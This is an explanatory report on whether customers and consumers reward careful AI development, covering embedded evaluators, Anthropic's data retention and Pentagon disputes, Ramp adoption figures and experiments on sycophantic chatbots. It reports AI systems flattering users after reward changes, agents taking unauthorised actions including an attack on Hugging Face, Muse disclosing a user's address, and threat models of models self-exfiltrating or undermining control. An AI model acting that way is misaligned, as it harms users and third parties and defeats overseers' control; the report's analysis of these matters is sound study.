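| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR's view of its risks and practices | Voluntary, on terms agreed with each evaluator |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Findings on selected questions about training and safeguards | Voluntary, on terms agreed with each assessor |
| White House accord, September 2026 | That a company has promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
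| Connecticut's pilot programme | Whether a system meets goals set by the state | A state law, signed in June 2026 |
| California's auditor registry | Who is on the state's list of AI auditors | A state register, which doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire anyone |
| Illinois's annual audits | The result of a yearly audit, if published | Compulsory from 2028 |

Signing the accord hardly distinguishes a developer, since most of the largest American AI companies support it. Illinois's audits will hold every company they cover to a minimum standard, so they won't show which companies are the most careful. The terms a developer offers its evaluators are more revealing. Letting outsiders read internal records and publish without approval is riskier for a company with something to hide, so a careless developer should be less willing to do it. Judging by the published terms, Anthropic has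 gone further in this direction with METR than OpenAI has with any evaluator. These terms are too recent to have had a visible effect on sales.

### What buyers can't see before a model's release

Buyers can check a released model's error rate, try to trick it with hidden instructions and see whether its answers change from week to week. They can't check how a developer responds when its own monitors raise an alarm, or how closely its staff supervise the models that help build the next one. Two developers could therefore sell equally reliable products while one takes far greater risks in its laboratory.

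Customers who tested OpenAI's released products in June would have found no sign of the Hugging Face attack, and neither would a professional who tested only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a model might copy itself somewhere its developer can't control it, or corrupt the training of its successor. This kind of carelessness matters most for a lineage of models, because buyers might reward a reliable model whose developer is already building a dangerous one.

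Some of the new assessments examine this stage directly. METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether they have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone could detect it from their reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

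These reports could give buyers information that no test of a finished product can, but some of it will soon be out of date. If OpenAI's customers switch to new models as quickly as Anthropic's do, many may be about to replace a model by the time a four-month investigation of it ends. Findings about how a company monitors its models and handles warnings should stay useful for longer, because the same staff and procedures often carry over to the next model.

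A large buyer could already require its AI supplier to give an evaluator employee-like access and the right to publish without approval. Anthropic could cite its agreement with METR, while OpenAI would probably have to widen its assessors' access first. Until its rivals met this requirement, Anthropic would have an advantage from how it develops models, even if all the companies' products worked equally well.

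## How do business customers react to strict safeguards and to safety failures?

In 2026 buyers could judge developers by more than certificates and test reports. Anthropic publicly refused a powerful customer, a government order took two of its models off the market, and several companies' models misbehaved in ways that made the news. Economists call such events natural experiments, because researchers can observe how people respond to a change without controlling it. The effects of these events are hard to isolate, because developers were also releasing new models and cutting prices in the same months.

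### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for companies from hostile countries. The Pentagon sent formal notice on 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

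The designation gave most customers no legal reason to stop using Claude. Anthropic said the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so even a defence contractor could keep using it for other work. A judge soon blocked the designation temporarily. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a page for investors.

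Consumers seem to have taken Anthropic's side. Code Mastery Centre's *Anthropic's Rise* (2026), a blog post, reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a single day and that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. The number of people who left could still be small, because few people remove an app on a normal day. OpenAI had also started showing ads to some ChatGPT users that month, which separately annoyed people.

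The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic also rose, by 4.9 percentage points to 24.4% in February, according to Greenberg's *Anthropic Adoption Surges, OpenAI Falters, Amid Military Contract Spat*. It rose by another 6.3 points in March. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* discussed the government's designation and concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off".

Trump's order came a day before the end of February, so it can't explain that month's growth. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) describes a company that had started the year with surging sales and several viral products. If Anthropic had kept growing at February's pace, it would have gained 4.9 points in March. The remaining 1.4 points of March's gain reflect the dispute and everything else that changed that month. In April the gain slowed to 3.8 points.

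Data from Okta, which sells software for managing logins, also suggest that the products mattered. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on one of Okta's measures in March. Okta links the growth of AI companies in this period to new abilities, including those of Claude Code, which had become popular a year earlier.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, nevertheless thinks the dispute helped. He writes that Anthropic's rise coincided with its popularity as a "foil" to the Trump administration, and he doubts that SpaceXAI will get similar help. Some of Anthropic's new customers may have chosen it more because they disliked the president than because they valued careful AI.

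The refusal cost Anthropic little in direct sales. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts make up under 1% of annual revenue, according to the prospectus. The Pentagon contract that Hegseth cancelled was worth $200m, Code Mastery Centre says. Even if Anthropic had received all of it in 2026, it would have been about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of that year.

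As calculated earlier, a company that loses 1% of its sales needs roughly 1% more from other customers to break even. For Anthropic, that was about a quarter of a percentage point on Ramp, or 4% of its growth there in March, assuming new customers spent as much as existing ones. New sales from the dispute could therefore have made up for the lost ones even if the dispute caused only a small part of that growth.

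Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the order and the designation, and that the government's view of it could affect commercial customers and partners. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also lists disagreement with its political and social positions as a risk, along with its failure to take a position. The company also lost the Pentagon as a customer, and that business might have grown. Fortune (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers.

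Commercial customers gave up nothing when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so their approval is poor evidence that they would pay for caution. A law firm, for example, could admire the refusal and keep using Claude as before. Customers' reactions to safeguards that interfere with their own work would be better evidence.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful publicly available model, on 9 June. Mint reports that some users balked at its guardrails. Businesses also bought less of it than Ramp had expected. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens. The data come from customers who use Ramp's software to manage token spending. These customers are disproportionately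 technology companies, so Ramp thinks Fable 5's share was probably even lower among other businesses.

Ramp blames the price of Fable 5, which was about $10 per million tokens, roughly twice that of Sol. Ramp concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the money to most businesses. Fable accounted for 11.4% of Anthropic customers' spending on the company's models and 6% of their tokens, so a Fable token also cost them about twice as much as an average token from Anthropic's other models.

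Price may not be the whole explanation. Fable's buyers also had to accept stricter guardrails and new rules on stored data, and the model was unavailable for almost three weeks soon after its release. Ramp's data records what customers paid but doesn't separate the effects of these other deterrents from the effect of price.

Anthropic could measure how much revenue its guardrails cost by offering the same model at the same price to two randomly chosen groups of low-risk customers, with looser filters for one group. If that group spent $105 for every $100 the other group spent, the stricter filters would be costing Anthropic about 5% of the other group's potential spending. Without such a comparison, a disappointing launch could be due to excessive caution or just a high price.

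### The dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic's rule on stored data caused the clearest customer backlash of the year. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which a developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. In June Anthropic said it would keep this data for at least 30 days when customers used Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, and that it would do the same for future frontier models.

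Keeping the data helps a developer detect misuse that only becomes visible across several requests. A hacker might ask a model to explain one piece of code, then to fix another, and later to connect to a server, and each request could look innocent on its own. Anthropic said it wanted the data for this kind of detection and would not use it for training.

Under Anthropic's terms, software reviewed the stored data by default, and the company could keep data longer during a safety investigation. Customers with zero data retention could continue using earlier models under their existing agreements, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

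Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". This is good evidence that the company was willing to risk some sales for safety.

The day after the launch, Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), an anonymous online digest. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who works closely with Anthropic as saying that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that AI developers might absorb their know-how. Both companies sell their own AI products, so they could gain from these fears.

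OpenAI then used the 30-day rule to compete for customers. On 19 August it publicly repeated that businesses could use its models with zero data retention and previewed a system to detect misuse while customers kept control of their data. Anthropic had already exempted its latest Opus model from the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

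In September, Anthropic announced a replacement for its data retention rule after talks with more than 100 business customers. Many of them, "especially in regulated industries", had found it difficult to use models that required retention, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without Anthropic storing their data.

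Anthropic began rolling out the new system on 23 November. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and answers on its own cloud service and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans the data for about 15 minutes to look for signs of a sophisticated attack.
3. If the software finds a possible attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic.
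4. The customer can read the relevant conversations and decides what to do. Anthropic can't read them.

This compromise keeps much of the original safeguard, but it protects buyers better than third parties. If a criminal has stolen an employee's password, the customer has good reason to investigate. But if the customer itself is attacking somebody, Anthropic receives only a warning and has to rely on the attacker to examine the evidence.

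The system could also bring in customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* quotes one company as saying that the safeguards let it use AI for sensitive work it couldn't give to AI before. Anthropic chose which comments to publish, but the point is plausible. Customers may pay for a safeguard that keeps data under their control, even when they would leave over one that sends the same data to the developer.

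Customers got Anthropic to change its policy without leaving in large numbers, and the number of businesses paying the company kept rising during the dispute. Its annualised revenue rose 38%, from $47bn in May to $65bn in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) collected. Anthropic might still have lost sales of Fable, because customers who objected to the rule could switch to another Claude model.

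### The export order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026), Anthropic said this forced it to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

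Customers lost access to Anthropic's best models without warning, and businesses say they dislike such unpredictability. But the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). OpenAI apparently gained very few customers that month, although it had an opportunity to win more.

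The order was a weak test of customer loyalty, because hardly anybody could have come to depend on Fable in three days. Customers might have reacted much more strongly to losing a model that had run their software for a year. Ramp also covers American businesses, and the foreign banks that looked for other suppliers after the order had more to fear, because another order could cut them off while their American competitors kept access.

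In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that similar orders could damage its reputation with customers and investors even if the government later withdraws them. The government imposed this restriction, whereas Anthropic had chosen the data rule itself. A less careful developer with an equally powerful model could have received the same order, so the episode is better evidence of the harm from losing access than of demand for caution.

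### Did customers leave after the safety failures?

From July to September, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had taken unauthorised actions, some affecting outside organisations. The incidents were serious enough for Anthropic to mention in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If businesses punish carelessness, some would be expected to have stopped paying for these companies' models.

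Ramp's monthly figures give no sign of this. The table shows how the share of businesses paying each developer changed, in percentage points.

| Month in 2026 | What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trump's order, on the 27th | +4.9 | −1.5 |
| March | Formal supply-chain designation | +6.3 | About 0 |
| April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| May | No major event of this kind | +2.5 | −0.1 |
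| June | Fable 5, the data rule and the export order | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| July | First incidents became public | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| August | First full month after those disclosures | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| September | More incidents, and price cuts | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| October | SpaceXAI grew quickly | +1.1 | 0 |

Monthly changes are safer to compare here than levels, because Ramp changed its method when it published the May figures in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Ramp also revises earlier months as more payments arrive.

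OpenAI's share on Ramp rose slightly in August, as it had in July. If 2% of its customers there had left in August, the loss would have been visible as a drop of about 0.8 points. New customers could have replaced some who left, but there is no sign of a large loss.

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in August. The incidents may have put off some new customers, though the company's monthly gains had been shrinking since April. By September more than half of the businesses on Ramp were already paying for AI, so developers had fewer potential new customers.

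Customers could also have kept their accounts and spent less. The top 1% of businesses by AI spending cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Ramp suggested that engineers' holidays might be part of the reason, but rejected that explanation a month later in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* because businesses had used more tokens over the same period.

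Falling prices explain the figures better. The average price that businesses paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, so a business could buy 69% more tokens for the same money. Businesses also told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff because those models did the work well enough.

Total spending on tokens rose by 42% in July but by only 1.5% over August and September combined, while usage continued to grow, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Businesses gave AI more work and paid less for each piece of it. If they had become afraid of AI agents, they would probably have given them less work.

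Business customers might have responded to the incidents by supervising AI more closely. Ramp's economists found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). This suggests that employees still start and supervise most of the work. But the comparison covers most of a year, and the incidents became public only near its end. The share could also have fallen because more ordinary office workers started using AI on weekdays.

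OpenAI's results are even harder to reconcile with a customer revolt. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, yet the company said its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and the business portion doubled. The total had grown by about 35% by mid-August, according to figures Willison collected, so it must have grown by roughly another 26% between then and the end of September, after the attack was public knowledge.

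These are OpenAI's own figures, and a run rate can exaggerate growth if the latest month was unusually good. GPT-5.6 had also increased sales in July, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Some customers may have left because of the attack while many more arrived for the new models. Still, customers didn't punish OpenAI much for its best-known safety failure, since its business revenue doubled that quarter.

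Spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp fell by 13% in September, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic's own incidents could have contributed, but so could its price cuts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that month. In October, spending on its tokens rose by 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI, according to Kharazian. OpenAI's larger increase would be odd if customers were moving away from careless developers.

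### How customers respond to data breaches

Researchers have a longer record of how people react when companies fail to protect data. Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, studied the share prices of companies attacked by hackers. Prices fell by roughly 1% on average when the hackers took customers' personal financial information, but did not fall significantly after other attacks. The researchers also found that sales grew more slowly afterwards at large companies and retailers that had lost such information.

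*The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) tracked individual shoppers and found that they spent less after a retailer announced a breach, but some moved to parts of the same retailer that the breach hadn't affected. Regular customers were more forgiving than occasional ones. An AI customer could similarly move sensitive work from one Claude model to another and still appear in Ramp's index as a business that pays Anthropic.

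These studies suggest that customers react most when they are the victims. The attack by OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, but a typical ChatGPT customer lost nothing. A leak of customers' own files would more closely resemble the breaches in which hackers took financial information, and might provoke a much stronger reaction.

The share-price evidence is hard to apply to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the incidents came to light, so researchers can't compare their prices just before and after the news. When Anthropic later went public, investors could consider its whole business, including its growth, costs and rivals, so its valuation can't isolate the effect of a single safety failure.

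### Why the response was weak

High switching costs are a poor explanation for the choices of most Ramp customers, because many already paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A May newsletter from Ramp (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (Kharazian, 2026) called the cost of moving between the two companies' models "minimal".

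Contracts don't seem to keep customers from leaving either. Businesses that have seen the large deals told Ramp that customers have more bargaining power and that the contracts rarely force them to increase their spending. However, a bank that needs months to validate a new model might have wanted to leave in July and still have been testing a replacement in October, so regulated buyers could still react later.

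Alternatively, customers may have seen no point in leaving because several leading suppliers had failed. If a customer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are equally risky, switching between them costs money without making the customer safer. That belief would protect each company from losing customers to the other, but suppliers that hadn't disclosed an incident should then have gained customers.

Some of them did grow, but the timing does little to support this theory. The share of AI-buying businesses that used platforms offering open models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, about a quarter of a point a month. It grew at almost the same pace after the first disclosures, reaching 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. Most businesses on these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. SpaceXAI grew faster, but its rise had begun by July, and Ramp attributes the later gains to the popularity of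 SpaceXAI's Grok Bot agent.

Businesses may still be preparing to rely less on the leading developers. Forlini reports that the incidents made companies more afraid that a model would copy or publish their data, and that more of them are discussing "sovereign AI", which means controlling their own system, for example by running an open model on their own computers. Setting this up takes time and expertise, and the model may be less capable, so the discussions could take a year or more to affect spending.

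Customers might also have forgiven developers that were open about their incidents, because an honest report gives a buyer some reason to expect that the developer will report the next problem too. But there is no good evidence that openness kept customers loyal in 2026. Researchers would need to compare developers that disclosed incidents voluntarily with developers whose similar incidents were exposed by outsiders, and the customers would have to know which developers had disclosed their own.

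Capability and price seem to explain business customers' choices best. OpenAI grew quickly when it released better models, and businesses moved routine work to cheaper ones. In the dispute over data retention, by contrast, the policy affected customers directly, and OpenAI offered similar products without it. A business that would immediately object to a developer storing its files for 30 days may do very little when the same developer's agents attack someone else.

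Preventing a serious incident can be profitable even if few customers would leave because of it. Suppose a developer has an annual revenue run rate of $40bn and a margin of 40%. If an incident reduced its sales by 2% for a year, it would lose $320m in profit. A $100m safety programme would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an incident by about 31 percentage points or more. If customers reacted so weakly that sales fell by only 0.2%, the developer would lose $32m in profit, and the programme wouldn't pay for itself even if it was certain to prevent the incident.

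## Do consumers reward AI that flatters, engages and permits more?

Businesses objected quickly when Anthropic's data rule affected them, but they had staff employed to read the terms. Most people who use a chatbot at home judge it by how the conversation goes. In experiments, people tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and often trust it more. This gives developers a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy, but flattery beyond what ordinary chatbots already offer seems to win no further approval.

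### How user ratings changed GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, and others whether users like it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

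A modest increase in the weight given to user approval can teach a model to flatter. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if approval counts for 40%. In this example, the model learns to flatter once approval counts for more than a third of the total.

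Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

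According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, a version of ChatGPT labelled "HH" became the favourite in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success.

This is some of the best evidence that consumers reward flattery, because it records what people did. But OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The tests had measured people's first reactions to the new version, and gave little indication of how they would feel about it after months.

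Users disagreed about ChatGPT's flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of it and found serious concern in about 9.5% and positive views in about 10%. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, but even among their discussions, only 1.3% reported lost trust.

In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested that the new model felt colder. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some people were therefore willing to pay for a model that OpenAI had already had to make less flattering.

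The protesters may have been a small minority. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the demand, since free users couldn't select the model, but most subscribers had evidently switched to others. The protesters may also have liked GPT-4o for its humour or writing style, so the protests don't measure the demand for flattery alone.

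Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem that would take substantial changes in training to fix. If every chatbot flatters its users to some degree, consumers who want blunt honesty have few products to switch to, so market shares are weak evidence of how many such consumers there are.

### Experiments on flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a single conversation with AI in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. They told one version of the model to treat the participant's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

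After talking to the approving version, people were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its answers 9% higher for quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

In the final version of the study, which *Science* published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the source of the advice mattered. They showed 801 people advice about an imaginary conflict and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but they preferred the flattering advice and were influenced by it whichever source they were told about.

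These experiments may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an AI that condemned the participant. Someone who dislikes being criticized by an AI might still be happy with a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, a neutral one that presented several views, and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random.

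Those who chose the agreeable chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' ratings of an agreeable and a neutral chatbot for practical advice and new perspectives. People seem to choose agreeable chatbots more for company than for information, and a large minority choose something else.

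Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people approve more of AI that flatters them more. They used instructions to create four versions of one OpenAI model: one that put accuracy first while remaining respectful, the ordinary default, one that flattered the user mildly, and one that flattered the user strongly. They assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss topics such as a four-day working week with it.

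The table lists their ratings alongside results from a separate accuracy test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The last two columns show how many points higher each version scored than the accuracy-first one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Answers still correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
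| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The default version was 22 percentage points less accurate than the accuracy-first version but received considerably more approval. The strongly flattering version was another 51 points less accurate than the default, and the researchers detected no further gain in approval. A developer that wants satisfied users therefore has no obvious reason to make an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, but it may lose some goodwill by making the chatbot much less so.

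Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way it was expressed. A developer might recover the lost approval by disagreeing more warmly. Participants never saw the accuracy results, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. They exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, which suggests that lower ratings don't always mean less use.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for the mildly flattering one, but their final emails were no better. The task may have been too easy to show a difference. If so, a careful developer will struggle to show ordinary users that honesty helps them with everyday tasks.

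### Can people tell when a chatbot is flattering them?

People can recognise strong flattery when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), an experiment on how people rate chatbots, participants rated very sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a normal curve, about 99% of people who used a very sycophantic chatbot rated it above the other group's average.

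Without such a prompt, people seem much less alert to flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", and in the 2025 version they did so about as often as people who had used the critical one. People who mistake agreement for an independent opinion have no reason to look for a more honest product.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them. The change in perception could still help careful developers commercially if it led some people to switch to their products.

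### Why public rankings reward style

Many people compare models on public leaderboards, and developers advertise a high place. The best known is LMArena, where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In a ranking of this kind, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

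A model's LMArena score rises with anything that wins votes, including length, headings and a friendly tone. If content gives model A a 20-point advantage over model B, but style gives model B a 50-point advantage, model B leads by 30 points and wins about 54% of votes with worse answers. LMArena can estimate and subtract the effect of length and formatting, and some models changed rank when it did so in 2024. The effect of agreeing with the user is harder to subtract because agreement is part of what an answer says.

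Meta showed in April 2025 how far a developer can tailor a model to such votes. It entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation on the leaderboard, where it reached second place. The version Meta released ranked far lower. A buyer who relied on the leaderboard would have expected a better model than they could get, and a rival that had spent the same effort on accuracy would have looked worse than it was.

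Leaderboard voters also judge each answer within minutes, so they can see whether it is clear and pleasant, but rarely whether advice about a job or a marriage would turn out well. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness.

### Companions and permissive products

Some products go further and offer friendship, romance or sexual content. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these people used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an app designed for companionship.

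Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI have hundreds of millions of users but earn little from each. The data firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that such apps would take in about $120m that year through the Apple and Google stores. Anthropic's revenue that year was about 38 times as large. The estimate leaves out payments on websites and what people pay for general assistants they use as companions, so actual demand is larger.

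Sales of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), allow a rough comparison of consumer demand for permissiveness and for capability. In July 2025 xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, and a few days later added animated companions, including a flirtatious anime character. Appfigures estimates reported by TechCrunch show that daily revenue from the iPhone app more than quadrupled after the new model came out. On the day the companions arrived, downloads rose by about 40% but revenue rose by only 9%. Many people downloaded the app out of curiosity and didn't pay, although a single day's sales are weak evidence of later subscriptions.

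Grok's image tools caused a much larger controversy. Around the start of 2026, people used them to make sexualised images of real women and children and posted the results on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could use the tool but it still brought in income. After further criticism, xAI blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

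Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose during the scandal, from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Apptopia data reported by Reuters. The growth could have come from the image tools, publicity or Grok's place inside X. Still, it suggests that most users didn't punish the developer for harm to other people, much as OpenAI's business customers didn't after the Hugging Face attack.

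Restrictions can also provoke users. In February 2023 Replika's owner removed erotic role-play, and customers who had formed relationships with their chatbots protested so strongly that it restored the feature for existing users the following month. After bereaved families sued, Character.AI accepted a larger loss in November 2025 by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from that December, but then postponed the change.

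The risk of losing access to customers can make permissive features unprofitable. Suppose a developer makes $10m a year in profit from an adult feature and $300m from all its sales through app stores. If the stores removed the app for three months, the developer would lose $75m. The feature would be unprofitable if it raised the yearly chance of removal by more than about 13 percentage points. Apple and Google can therefore impose a standard of care that few consumers ask for, as banks do with their suppliers.

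But app stores don't screen out every careless product. In September 2026 Meta's Muse agent reached first place in Apple's store within days of its launch. The New Republic describes a report that Muse accepted a low offer for something a user was selling on Facebook and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling him. Most early downloads came from people who couldn't yet have known how reliable Muse was.

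### Speed and free access

Consumers also give up accuracy for speed. In late 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending some of its free users' harder questions to reasoning models, which answer more accurately but can take minutes. Wired reported that the automatic system had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Someone choosing a recipe probably won't wait a minute for a more reliable answer, though a bank with a question about a loan might.

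Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, which limits a safety premium even more directly. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users by April 2025, and reports later that year put the share who paid at about 5%. Free users can reward a careful developer only by using its product more often, recommending it or looking at more advertisements.

Advertising gives a developer a reason to keep people chatting longer. If someone uses a free chatbot for 30 minutes a day instead of 20, the developer can show 50% more advertisements. If the same person pays a flat $20 a month, the extra ten minutes bring in no revenue and add to the developer's computing costs. A subscription business still wants people to enjoy the product enough to renew, so it has some reason to flatter them, but less reason to prolong the conversation.

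The New Republic reports that Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 when the company introduced advertisements. She argued that OpenAI risked copying social media companies, which design their products to maximise the time people spend on them. OpenAI has said that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but a company could keep advertisers out of the answers and still train its model to keep people using it for longer.

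### Evidence that consumers value honesty and privacy

What people say they want from AI favours careful developers. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG across 47 countries found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. A developer could therefore win customers by being more trustworthy, although many people already use AI they don't trust.

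Surveys of this kind record stated preferences, and the experiments on flattery show how far these can differ from what people choose. Someone can sincerely want truthful AI and still enjoy a chatbot that takes their side in an argument. These preferences conflict only when the truth is unwelcome, a situation surveys rarely cover.

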